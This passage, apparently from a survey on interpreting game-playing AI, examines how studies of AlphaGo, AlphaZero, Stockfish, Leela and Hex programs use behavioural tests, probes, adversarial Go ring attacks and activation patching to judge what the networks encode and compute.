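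Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons that the move's value must have been very high to make up for such a low policy. The selection rule described earlier for AlphaZero gives some idea of how hard it is for such a move to get even one visit. If the constant is again 1.5, the favorite has a policy of 0.50, and every visit to the favorite returns a value of 0.10, then a rival with a policy of 0.0001 gets its first visit only after about 450,000 visits to the favorite. If the favorite's value is exactly 0, the rival gets its first visit after about 5,000. These figures aren't estimates for the real match, because AlphaGo used other settings and also drew on fast playouts to the end of the game, but they show how easily a search could miss such a move.

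Only some of the descriptions people gave of move 37 fit these numbers. "No human would play that" is close to what the policy estimated. "It played by intuition" is wrong if intuition means the policy, which gave the move a very low probability. A Go player quoted on Google DeepMind's page about AlphaGo thought the program was "merely a machine" until one of its moves convinced him that it was creative. The numbers neither support nor refute his description, because calling a move creative implies nothing about how the program found it.

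To a spectator, the rook move and move 37 both looked like moves a strong player would reject at a glance. The rook move came from a fault, while move 37 came from a long search that kept returning good values for it. People knew the causes were different only because the developers reported what had happened inside the machines.

### Hex positions that require a particular reply

Ordinary games are poor tests because a good move usually has several possible reasons. Researchers can instead build positions in which a player who lacks a certain concept should lose. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) did this in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* for Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells, each trying to build a chain between their own two sides of the board. They studied a program that another researcher had trained with AlphaZero's method on a nine-by-nine board.

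Hex players learn a number of standard patterns, and the study used nine.

- The *bridge* consists of two stones with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other, so the stones are as good as joined. The *crescent*, *trapezoid* and *span* are larger patterns with the same property.
- An *edge* template guarantees that a stone can reach the side of the board.
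- In a ladder, the attacker pushes along the board and the defender has to block every step. A *bottleneck* lets the defender hold out, whereas an *escape*, a stone already standing in the ladder's path, lets the attacker break through.
- A *dead* cell can't affect the result whoever fills it, and a *captured* cell is as good as filled already. Neither is worth a move.

For each concept, the researchers made 100 test boards, each with the pattern in a random place and connected to the player's edges. They gave the opponent a chain that would win unless the player completed the pattern, and added random stones to make the position legal. In a bridge test, the opponent fills one of the two cells and the program has to fill the other or lose. Dead and captured cells have no winning reply, so the program passed the test if it never filled them while playing the game out against itself.

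The forcing was necessary because the program's training rewards a win equally whether it comes now or ten moves later. In one position where a single move would have ended the game, the program usually chose a slower winning move. A spectator might conclude that it had overlooked the connection. When the researchers removed the opponent's threat from the tests, the program passed fewer of them, probably because it had no incentive to win immediately.

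The researchers ran the tests on 21 versions of the program saved during training, though an appendix lists 20. By the end, the program could use all seven of the connecting and ladder patterns to win. Most of the improvement came about halfway through training, and the full program, which includes search, began to pass the tests before the network alone did. This order is expected from AlphaZero's method, in which the policy learns to imitate the search, but it also weakens the tests as evidence of a concept. After the opponent intrudes into a bridge, every reply but one loses almost at once, and a search of a few moves can discover this without recognizing a bridge.

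The study also examined the network's activations. For each concept, the researchers made about 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some without, and trained a simple probe on each layer's activations to tell them apart. They trained a second set of probes on the same boards with the cells shuffled in a fixed way, which keeps the information but destroys the patterns. The difference in accuracy between the two sets measures how much the network's own processing adds. By this measure, the network encoded most patterns well, but dead and captured cells less well. Patterns that would decide the game immediately were easiest to detect in the last layers, while those that mattered only later were easiest to detect in the middle layers.

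The program's test results began to improve earlier in training than the probes' accuracy did, so for a time it had started to succeed with bridges although the probes had hardly begun to find them in its network. Someone who inferred from its play during that time that the network encoded the concept would have been wrong. The same inference would have been correct later, but the play changed too little to show when.

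Lovering and colleagues note that they did not run a counterfactual test, which would check whether the program misplays a pattern on boards where its network fails to recognize it. Without that test, the probes show that the concepts can be decoded from the network and the behavioral tests show that the program can act on them, but nobody has shown that the encoded concepts cause the moves. The researchers also note that a single idea, "interrupt the opponent's chain when it is about to win", would cover all the forced tests. Pass rates differed somewhat between patterns, which suggests that the patterns made some difference, but it remains possible that the single idea describes the program's play.

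Even failures can be hard to interpret. At the end of training, the program still played pointless cells in about a quarter of the tests for dead and captured cells. It may not have recognized these cells, or it may have played them because the game was already won and a wasted move would not change the result. A failure is clear evidence against a description only when the move could have affected the result.

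### Rings of stones in Go

The best-known failure of this kind is in Go, and programs did lose games because of it. A group of stones in Go is safe, or alive, if it surrounds two separate empty points, because the opponent can't fill both at once. By the early 2020s, the leading programs beat every professional, and anyone watching would have said they could identify which groups were alive.

Researchers then trained a second program only to beat one of these champions. It played Go badly by ordinary standards, but it learned to let its opponent build a ring of stones around a small living group and then to surround the ring from outside. The champion kept playing as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save it. Programs from other developers had the same weakness, and a strong amateur learned the method and used it to beat them without a computer's help.

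The description "it knows which groups are alive" had fitted an enormous number of games because large rings seldom arise when both sides play normally. The ring games show that it is false as a general statement about how the programs judge groups, but it is still accurate as a summary of ordinary play, which is what most people want it for. One guess about what the programs compute instead is that a network that passes information from each point to its neighbors counts the same safe points repeatedly on the way round a ring. This guess fits the defeats, but other explanations might too, and choosing between them requires looking inside the network.

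Developers tried to repair the fault by adding ring positions to the training games. The retrained programs resisted the original attack much better, but when researchers trained new attackers against them, the attackers still found ways to win, some by using variations on the ring. A network of a different design was also vulnerable. After each repair, the description "now it understands rings" fitted the positions that people had already tried. Lovering and colleagues mention an earlier case that should perhaps have served as a warning, in which a very strong Go program had only partly mastered ladders, which human beginners learn to read.

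### Testing explanations on unseen continuations

The ring games suggest that people should judge a description on positions other than those it was made to fit. Press and Golubev apply this idea to explanations of single moves. They compare the best move in a chess position with a weaker alternative, and look for a motif that tends to hold after the best move but not after the weaker one. A motif is a yes-or-no property of the board, such as a passed pawn or pressure on the enemy king. Each is written as a short computer function, so anyone can check it on any board.

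The test uses 100 positions from master games. In each position, the best move keeps an advantage worth about a pawn, and the alternative loses it.

1. Stockfish 18 plays on from both moves along several plausible lines. Positions that keep the advantage after the best move are positives, and positions reached after the weaker move are negatives.
2. Stockfish also follows the good line for a while and then makes a weaker move that throws the advantage away. These positions are nearby negatives. They look much like the positives, but the advantage has gone.
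3. A language model sees four positives and four negatives and proposes motifs.
4. The motifs then face 24 new boards: eight positives, eight negatives and eight nearby negatives. A motif's score is the lowest of its three accuracies.

A motif that correctly classifies all eight positives, seven negatives and two nearby negatives therefore scores 25 percent. The nearby negatives catch motifs such as "Black has a pawn on d6", which may separate the two original groups perfectly but still be true after the advantage is gone.

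Language models that proposed motifs directly from the boards they saw did badly. One, Fable 5, offered a motif that checked whether White's queen stood on d1 and Black's on a5. Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, first builds a stock of general motifs. The model proposes 100, and a program checks each one on 200,000 positions, half of them good for the player to move and half bad. The program keeps a motif if it is true noticeably more often in the good positions and doesn't largely duplicate a better one. For example, "ahead in material" holds in 61.5 percent of the good positions and 5.5 percent of the bad ones. To explain a particular move, BinProp picks up to three motifs from the stock that fit the eight boards shown.

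| Language model | Average score when prompted directly (%) | Average score with BinProp (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1 | 29.6 |
| Opus 5 | 4.9 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5 | 25.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1 | 23.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9 | 21.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 10.2 | 17.4 |

All eight models improved, though DeepSeek's gain is small enough to be chance. Press and Golubev also ran two earlier methods with Fable 5, and both scored far below BinProp. One has a language model write a plan from engine lines, and scored at most 2.8 percent, slightly less than direct prompting. The other bases its commentary on concepts that probes find in Leela's network, and scored 5.1 percent, slightly more than direct prompting. Both methods produce prose, which a language model had to translate into functions before scoring, and the translation may have lost some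 of the content.

The scores are also low in absolute terms. A function that tossed a coin for every board would be right about half the time in each group of eight, and the lowest of three such results averages about 35 percent, more than any model achieved. The comparison is unfair to real motifs, because most of them change slowly. One that holds in a positive position tends to hold in the nearby negatives too, and then it scores close to zero. The test is therefore useful for comparing methods that propose real motifs, but a score of 30 percent doesn't mean that the motifs explain 30 percent of anything.

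Press and Golubev offer two other reasons to take the score seriously. They fitted simple evaluators to sets of ten motifs, and when asked which of two continuations was better, the evaluators fitted to higher-scoring sets chose the same one as Stockfish more often. They also asked 15 titled players to choose between explanations with the methods' names hidden. The players preferred BinProp's in 60 percent of 232 answers, though the margin of error gives a range of 48 to 71 percent. When two players judged the same pair of explanations, they agreed only 63 percent of the time. Titled players evidently differ about what makes a good explanation of a move, even when they aren't asked how the engine found it.

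A motif that did well on this test would be a better description of the play than most commentary, because it would have held in positions its author never saw. It still wouldn't show how the engine chose the move, and Press and Golubev say that they don't measure this. Their method, BinProp, takes two moves and a set of continuations, so it gives the same explanation for any program that prefers the same move. They apply it to AlphaGo's move 37, using a different program, KataGo, to supply the alternatives and the continuations. BinProp finds three properties that hold after AlphaGo's move and not after the others. It would have found the same three if AlphaGo had played the move because of a bug like Deep Blue's.

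## Reading human concepts from a network's activations

The main body of AlphaZero's network has 20 layers. For every position, each layer produces 16,384 numbers, called activations, with 256 for each square of the board. None is labeled with a concept such as "mobility". McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, trained probes to find out which chess concepts a simple rule could recover from these activations. They published a preprint in 2021 and a revised paper in the journal *PNAS* in 2022.

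### Defining a concept as a function

A probe needs an exact target, so the researchers define a concept as a function that gives every position a number. The simplest functions return 1 for yes and 0 for no. For example, "has the bishop pair" is 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each color of square. Others return a count or a score.

For the harder concepts, the researchers used the evaluation code of Stockfish 8, the version Sadler and Regan had compared with AlphaZero. Each term of the evaluation was a ready-made function, as was the total score. Most have several variants, for White, Black or the difference between them, and for different phases of the game, making 93 functions in all. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, mostly for narrower questions, such as whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once, whether the player can capture the opponent's queen, and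 how many isolated pawns each side has.

This makes the question testable but also changes it slightly. Stockfish scores king safety with one formula, which programmers tuned for its particular search, and a grandmaster might often disagree with the score. If a probe can't recover that score from AlphaZero's network, the network may not evaluate king safety at all, or it may evaluate it differently.

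### Training and scoring a probe

The procedure for one concept and one layer has four steps.

1. Pick 100,000 games at random from ChessBase's archive of human games and discard duplicate positions.
2. For each sampled position, compute the concept with its function, and run the network to record the layer's activations.
3. Fit a rule that predicts the concept from the activations, using up to 100,000 positions.
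4. Score the rule on positions that played no part in the fitting. For concepts with a numerical score, there were 30,000 of these.

The rule is a weighted sum of the layer's activations z₁, z₂ and so on, plus a constant:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

If c is the true value of the concept, training looks for the weights that make

average of (g(z) − c)² + λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

as small as possible, with a similar penalty on b. The first part is the prediction error. The second part charges for every weight that isn't zero, so the probe ends up using only a small fraction of the activations, and λ sets how high the charge is. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe also squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. AlphaZero's own network stays fixed throughout.

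Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful one could do the chess analysis itself. A probe as complex as Stockfish could compute Stockfish's king safety from the piece positions alone, so its success would not be evidence about AlphaZero. But a simple probe can miss information that the network has. McGrath and colleagues imagine a network that marks a capturable queen by an activation at the queen's square. A probe needs 64 weights to read this for every square. With a high penalty on weights, it may keep only those for squares where queens are often captured, and then it will score badly even though the network has all the information.

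The score for numerical concepts is r², which is 1 minus the probe's total squared error divided by the total squared error of always guessing the average. Suppose a concept has the values 1, 2, 3 and 6 in four positions, and the probe predicts 2, 2, 3 and 5. The probe's squared errors add up to 2, while those from guessing the average, 3, add up to 14, so r² is 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1.

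### Baselines for comparison

A high score is only interesting if the same probe would do worse without the trained network. McGrath and colleagues made three comparisons.

- They trained probes on the network's raw input. If these do just as well, the concept was easy to read from the board to begin with.
- They trained probes on the activations of a network with random weights, since even random mixing of the input can make some concepts easier to read.
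- They gave each position a random number as its "concept". A probe that could predict those numbers would be able to fit anything, but in fact the scores were zero everywhere.

The shuffled boards in the Hex study served a similar purpose.

The first comparison also clarifies what it means for a network to encode a concept. Every concept here is a function of the position, so the input already contains all the information, and a layer can only rearrange it so that a simple rule can read it. The difference in material, for example, is a weighted sum over the pieces on the board. An unrestricted linear rule could compute it from the raw input, but it would need hundreds of weights, one for each type of piece on each square. The sparse probe could not predict the difference from the untrained network's activations. It could from the trained network's, and it did better in deeper layers, so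 the network seems to gather the material difference into a small number of activations.

### What the probes recovered

The researchers repeated the procedure for every concept, at every layer, and for many versions of the network saved across a million training steps. A second training run gave very similar results.

| Concept | Result in the trained network |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | r² above 0.75 after ten layers |
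| Being in check; being able to capture the queen | Accuracy rises over the first layers |
| The opponent threatens mate in one | Accuracy keeps rising through the network |
| Stockfish's scores for threats and imbalance | Accuracy peaks in an early layer, then falls sharply |
| Number of pawns on squares of the bishop's color | Low accuracy even at its peak |

The total score was almost unreadable from the network's activations early in training. It started to become much easier to read after 16,000 steps, and the improvement leveled off at about 128,000. Many other concepts started to become easier to read at around 32,000 steps, about when the network's choice of opening moves was changing fastest.

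The gradual rise for checks and captures fits the network's design. Each layer combines information only from neighboring squares, so the network needs several layers to detect that a bishop attacks something across the board. Predicting a mate threat also requires considering the opponent's possible moves. McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that the network looks at least one move ahead. Other researchers have since tested this idea by intervening on the network.

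It is harder to say what it means when a concept fades. The researchers suggest that the network either uses threats and imbalance in intermediate calculations and then discards them, or later encodes them in a way that a linear rule can't read. Suppose an early layer has one activation for threats and another for danger to the king, and a later layer keeps only the first minus the second. A probe on the later layer could recover neither concept, though both would affect the output. So we can't infer from fading that a network ignores a concept, though a concept it never used could fade in the same way.

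Low probe scores are less informative than high ones. A few concepts scored near zero at every layer, and the low-scoring concepts mostly concern pawns. The network may not compute these concepts, or the probe may need more weights to track pawns, and so incur a higher penalty, because there are usually more of them on the board than other pieces. The researchers also admit that there is no r² threshold at which a concept counts as present.

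### Positions with a capturable queen

McGrath and colleagues also examined the 0.05 percent of test positions where the layer-ten probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. In twelve of these positions, the probe predicted a better score for White than Stockfish gave, and in all twelve Black's queen could be captured.

The pattern probably arises because the two programs search differently. Stockfish's formula counts a queen even when it is about to be captured, because the search will play out the capture before relying on the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for the coming capture. The probe was trained to reproduce Stockfish's number, but its errors were largest in positions where that number was a poor guide to who was winning.

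This suggests that the activations carry something closer to the network's own evaluation of the position, which agrees with Stockfish's score most of the time. If so, it would be wrong to say that AlphaZero's network encodes Stockfish's evaluation, and an r² of 0.75 doesn't reveal the error. Twelve positions are few, but the researchers did not search for a striking case; this was the first combination of concept, layer and training step they tried.

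### Predicting the value from concepts

Probes connect concepts to activations, and they leave open how either relates to the network's output. In a separate analysis, McGrath and colleagues left the activations aside and predicted the network's value from the concepts:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The function tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1, the same range as the value. When the only concepts were differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights moved towards the piece values that beginners learn, and were close to them after 128,000 training steps.

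The researchers then used six of Stockfish's terms, each scaled by how much it varies from position to position. Material was important early in training. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility grew substantially only from about 32,000 steps, and the weight for imbalance ended near zero. Before seeing any of these results, Kramnik had formed a similar impression from games alone, comparing versions of AlphaZero from different points in training using 100 games for each pair. He thought the version at 16,000 steps misjudged material, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety.

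The agreement makes both accounts more believable. But the formula predicts the network's value from outside, much as Kramnik described its play, so both support only the claim that the description fits the network's behavior.

It is tempting to use these weights to check Kasparov's remark that AlphaZero prioritizes activity over material, by comparing the weight for mobility with the weight for material. The trouble is that chess concepts overlap. A side with more space usually has more mobile pieces, and the regression has to divide the credit between the two. Suppose that mobility and space have a correlation of ρ, and that the value has a correlation of a with mobility and b with space. In an ordinary linear regression on scaled concepts, the weights are

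mobility: (a − ρb) / (1 − ρ²)  space: (b − ρa) / (1 − ρ²)

| ρ | a | b | Weight for mobility | Weight for space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.79 | −0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.21 | 0.79 |

In the first row, the network seems to rate positions lower for having more space, although positions with more space have higher values on average. A small change in the correlations reverses the result. With 100,000 positions, chance is unlikely to cause such a change, but choosing different games or using a slightly different formula for mobility could.

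For the same reason, the near-zero weight for imbalance doesn't show that the bishop pair, for example, has no effect on the network's output, since other terms may account for that effect. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, fitted a similar model to Stockfish's network. They left out material and imbalance when the model already included piece counts and the bishop pair, so that two features wouldn't represent the same thing.

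### A decodable concept with no effect

McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation and not causation. A very small network shows how far apart these can be. Suppose its first layer computes the player's lead in material, m, and the danger to the opponent's king, k, and combines them into two activations:

h₁ = 10 + m + k  h₂ = 10 + m − k

The value is then 0.05 · (h₁ + h₂) − 1. A probe can recover the danger exactly as (h₁ − h₂)/2.

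| m | k | h₁ | h₂ | Probe's estimate of k | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 15 | 7 | 4 | 0.1 |
| −2 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 1 | −0.2 |
| −2 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 4 | −0.2 |

The probe's r² is 1, and both activations change whenever k changes. But k cancels when the network adds the activations, so the value depends only on material. It would be false to say that this network "values attacks on the king".

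The comparisons with baselines would not reveal that the network computes k without using it. If k depends on several attackers in combination, as king danger did in the simple formula with percentages, a linear probe can't read it from the raw board, and it would also fail on random numbers. A probe on the network's activations would succeed, because the network does compute the danger, so k would pass both tests. If players who lead in material also tend to have the stronger attack, k will even correlate with the value.

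AlphaZero's policy and value share the same 20 layers, so a concept may be there because one of them uses it and still have no effect on the other. This is possible even if training removes calculations that neither uses.

Researchers can't settle the matter simply by changing the position, either. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its king from attack. Moving the queen to where the opponent can't capture it leaves the king in check, so two concepts change at once.

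The study covers only AlphaZero's network, and the search can select a different move from the one the network's policy favors. Even a concept that the network uses might therefore not affect the moves AlphaZero plays.

### Stockfish's network and Stockfish's formulas

Stockfish 14.1 contained both a neural network and the older handcrafted evaluation, so Pálsson and Björnsson could compare the two within one program. They took 100,000 positions from a set that Leela had generated and tried to predict each evaluation from the 13 handcrafted terms. They used Shapley values to divide the credit among overlapping terms. A term's Shapley value is how much r² rises when the term is added to a set of other terms, averaged over the possible sets. The table lists seven of the 13 terms.

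| Term | Share in handcrafted evaluation | Share in neural evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| Winnable (lowers the score in endings that are hard to win) | 0.147 | 0.187 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Space | 0.008 | 0.002 |

The shares for the handcrafted evaluation add up to 1 over all 13 terms because that evaluation is the sum of the terms. For the neural evaluation they add up to about 0.75, which doesn't match the statement in the paper's text that the terms explain less than half of the variation. By either figure, the handcrafted terms leave out a good deal of what the network responds to.

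King safety's share fell by more than three quarters. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network evaluates king safety in a different and better way than the handcrafted formula does. They looked at positions where the two evaluations clearly favored opposite sides. The formula often overestimated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, while the network's evaluation was more realistic. The network's evaluation also accounted for forks and mating attacks that the formula would need a search to find. So "it takes king safety into account" may well be true of the network, even though the best-known formula for king safety predicts little of what the network does.

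They also trained probes on the network's input and on its first hidden layer. For every concept, probes were more accurate on the hidden layer than on the input. Accuracy more than quadrupled for the winnable term, which has the second-largest share in the table, but hardly rose for space, which has one of the smallest. From these results, probes appear to do best on the concepts that matter most.

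### Probe accuracy and importance

In his doctoral thesis at Reykjavik University, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson (2024) tested this more directly. For each concept, he trained one version of Stockfish's network on ordinary data and another on data without the positions that contained the concept. The two versions then played each other. If the second version did much worse, he counted the concept as important. He found that these results correlated only moderately with the accuracy of the probes.

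The match improved when Pálsson used a small neural network as the probe instead of a linear rule, and measured how much less accurate the probe was on the network that had missed the concept than on the ordinary one. Taking this difference probably removes some of the accuracy that is unrelated to what a network learned from examples of the concept. Pálsson cites earlier work in which probes could still partly predict a concept after researchers had deleted it from a network's training data.

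He also trained a network to compress chess positions and reconstruct them. The compressed version must have contained whatever the network reconstructed, but linear probes failed to find some of that information. Linear probes can therefore miss information that a later layer uses, as well as find a concept that has no effect, as in the small network above.

Pálsson's measure of importance also has limits. Positions with a bishop pair tend to share other features, and a network that never trains on them misses those features too. A retrained network may also learn a substitute for the missing concept. The measure shows how much a network loses by never seeing examples of a concept, which isn't quite the same as how much the original network relies on that concept when it evaluates a position.

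### Words from Go commentaries

Researchers can also define concepts by what people say instead of by formulas. McGrath and colleagues mention a study of Go programs in which Tomlin and colleagues took concepts from people's written comments on Go games. A probe for such a concept has to predict from the activations whether a commentator used a certain word about the position.

Labels taken from commentary are closer to the way players use a term, because nobody has to write a rule for it first. They are also less complete, since commentators mention what they find interesting and may leave a familiar pattern unnamed. A probe trained on these labels might therefore learn when commentators tend to mention a pattern, rather than when the pattern is on the board.

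### A chess network on shuffled starting positions

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) used expert labels to study a different kind of network, a transformer with 270 million parameters and 18 layers. Most language models are also transformers. This one reads the position as a line of text and plays at grandmaster level without search. It plays much worse, closer to an amateur, at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces on the back rank. The rules and strategic ideas stay largely the same, but memorized openings become useless.

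The researchers took positions for six strategic concepts from a published test set for standard chess. They then collected 240 positions from strong players' Chess960 games, 40 for each concept, and had experts label them. They trained three kinds of probe at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15.

In the early layers, linear probes were right roughly 70 to 85 percent of the time. By layer 15, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent, not much better than guessing. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers, which produce the strong play, move away from human concepts towards "alien representations".

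The fall in accuracy is clear, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. The last layers have to produce a move, and a network that had used center control to choose it might not need to keep center control in readable form. The high accuracy in the early layers also needs a baseline, because these layers are close to the raw position and the main results don't show how well a probe would do on the position alone.

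The researchers trained probes on standard chess and applied them to Chess960 to test whether the concepts carry over to unfamiliar positions. The table gives the results for the sparse linear probe.

| Concept | Standard chess (%) | Chess960 (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- and c-pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 6.8 |
| Advancing the f-, g- and h-pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 8.8 |
| Center control | 77.2 | 72.9 | 4.3 |
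| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 11.2 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 7.1 |
| Pawn play in the center | 85.7 | 74.6 | 11.1 |

The paper's text reports a drop of 10 to 20 percent, but the drops in its own figures are mostly smaller. They range from 1.5 to 11.7 points across all three kinds of probe and average about 7.6. The linear probes keep most of their accuracy above chance, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the network recognizes only memorized patterns.

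Part of the drop may also come from the probes. In standard chess, a knight outpost tends to occur with certain pawn structures and a castled king. A probe that learned to rely on these will do worse when the pieces start elsewhere, even if the network encodes outposts equally well in both games. Training new probes on Chess960 positions should correct for this, but when the researchers did so, the sparse probe improved for three concepts and got worse for the other three. They take the generally low accuracy as a sign that these positions are harder for the network to interpret. But the new probes may have had too little training data, since 240 positions are very few for selecting among more than a thousand activations.

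## Changing the network's insides: the test case of look-ahead

When a program sacrifices a piece and soon forces checkmate, commentators say that it saw the combination, a forced sequence that usually starts with a sacrifice. The phrase is easy to justify for a program that searches, because the later moves are in its search tree. It is less clear what a policy network without search could have seen. The network may work out later moves within a single pass, which would be look-ahead. Or it may have learned that a knight jump next to a castled king is often strong, and give the sacrifice a high probability because the position resembles others where such a jump worked. Both kinds of network could play the same moves.

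A probe can't settle this, so the researchers behind three studies intervened on one of Leela's policy networks, which they ran without search.

### Puzzles that need more than a pattern

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line for both sides. They wanted positions where recognizing a familiar pattern would probably not be enough, so they discarded every puzzle that a smaller and weaker Leela network could solve. They also discarded those that the main network got wrong, because it may never have represented the winning line. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

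In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives mate on h4. The question is whether the network computes anything about that rook move when it chooses the knight move.

The network is a transformer with 15 layers that keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. It scores a move using the final activations on the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about later moves on the squares those moves involve. If so, the activations on h4 should affect the score of the knight move to g6, even though no piece will reach h4 until White's second turn.

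### Swapping activations between two positions

They tested this by activation patching, which replaces some of a network's activations with those from a different input.

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the winning move.
2. Change one detail of the position, for example by adding or removing a piece. Run the network on the changed position and save its activations.
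3. Run the network on the original puzzle again, but at one layer replace the activations of a single square with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the probability of the winning move falls.

A large fall means the square carried information that the network needed and that differed between the two positions. A change as large as removing White's queen would alter the information on nearly every square, so the test would reveal nothing specific about look-ahead. The researchers therefore generated many small changes and kept those that strongly affected the main network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's.

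They measured the effect in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. Patching the follow-up square at layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. For each puzzle, they also found the largest effect among the 61 squares that had no special role. It averaged only 0.55, which lowers 50 percent to 37 percent.

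Two other squares had large effects, for less interesting reasons. The changed square has the largest effect in early layers because it is the only difference in the input. The square where the winning move lands has the largest effect in late layers because it feeds directly into the output. In the knight puzzle, the square with the largest effect is h6 (the changed square) in an early layer, then h4 in the middle of the network, and finally g6.

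### Cutting a single connection

If information about the rook is on h4 in the middle layers and affects g6 later, attention heads must carry it there, because they move information between squares in a transformer. Each layer of this network has 24 heads, and each head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, which control how much information moves from one square to the other. Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, and L12H12, head 12 in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8 percent of the puzzles, its largest weight was the one for moving information from the follow-up square to the landing square of the first move.

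The researchers then set that weight, one of about 1.5 million attention weights, to zero. Removing a component this way is called ablation. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

Another ablation makes it less likely that h4 matters because of something true on the current board, such as a rook's open path to it. Even a network that only recognized attacking patterns would need that fact. Some of the network's 360 heads have weights that resemble the moves of a particular piece, and the researchers identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. They reasoned that if the network computes what a rook could do from h4, it might use the rook heads to carry information from h4 to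 the squares that a rook there would attack.

So they blocked the information leaving the follow-up square in the heads for the piece that would move there. They left open the path back to the piece's starting square, so that the network could still take account of the move itself. For this test they used only puzzles whose winning line continued after the follow-up. In 60 percent of them, the log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. Because the piece is not yet on the follow-up square, this result is hard to explain unless the network computes something about the position after the piece arrives.

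The researchers also trained a probe on pairs of squares to find where the follow-up would land. After layer 12, the probe was right in 92 percent of cases, while the same kind of probe was right in only 15 percent on a network with random weights.

### How much of the combination the network sees

For these puzzles, the follow-up can be decoded from inside the network, and the network uses it. The description "It saw the combination" is therefore much better supported than one that only fits the moves played. It still doesn't explain how the network computes the follow-up or decides that the follow-up wins, and Jenner and colleagues have no precise account of either.

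They also found no comparable effect for the square of the opponent's reply. The reply in these puzzles is usually obvious, so the network may have little to work out. Or damaging the information about the best reply may not make the first move look any worse. Either way, the result doesn't fully match the ordinary meaning of "seeing a combination", because a person who claims to have seen one has normally considered what the opponent will do.

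The study followed only the winning line, so it could not show whether the network compares that line with others. The puzzles were also unusual. In 83 percent of them, compared with 47 percent of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, typically because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply lands elsewhere, so the evidence is strongest for difficult sacrifices that the network gets right. The results offer little support for a commentator's claim that the network "saw" the point of a quiet move in an ordinary game.

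### Longer lines and other kinds of puzzle

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined moves further along the winning line. He sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square and found that different attention heads mattered for different patterns.

| Where the first three moves land | Heads with a strong effect when patched |
|---|---|
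| The reply captures on the first square, the follow-up lands elsewhere | L12H12 |
| All three land on one square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| The reply and the follow-up share a new square | None |
| Three different squares | None |

The network may still look ahead in the last two cases by spreading the work over many heads. But anyone who studied only the puzzles in the first row might have concluded that L12H12 is where the network looks ahead. Some heads also behaved differently depending on whether the line ended in checkmate.

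Cruz found traces of the fifth and seventh moves in the network. This count includes both players' moves, so the seventh is the fourth move by the player whose turn it is. His probes were less accurate for more distant moves. Their accuracy for the seventh move was low, though still higher than that of probes on a random network, and he thinks this move is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. Saying that the network "saw the whole combination" would therefore be an exaggeration for long lines.

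How much a later move mattered also depended on the kind of puzzle. Patching the square of the player's third move had a strong effect when the opponent had just captured a piece and the player moved elsewhere, but hardly any when the player recaptured. The same pattern appeared for the follow-up, and Cruz suggests that the network handles the player's later moves in similar ways. The opponent's moves again differed from the player's. Cruz found some information about them using probes, but patching their squares had no significant direct effect.

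He also used 609 puzzles to study alternative lines. When he disrupted the squares that belonged to one line, the network often switched to the first move of the other, and he concludes that it considers several lines at once. We would expect this switch from a player that compares lines, but it could also happen in a network that scores each first move separately, because lowering one score leaves the other highest. The switch alone is therefore not enough to support the description "it weighed up two combinations".

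### Reading a move from every layer

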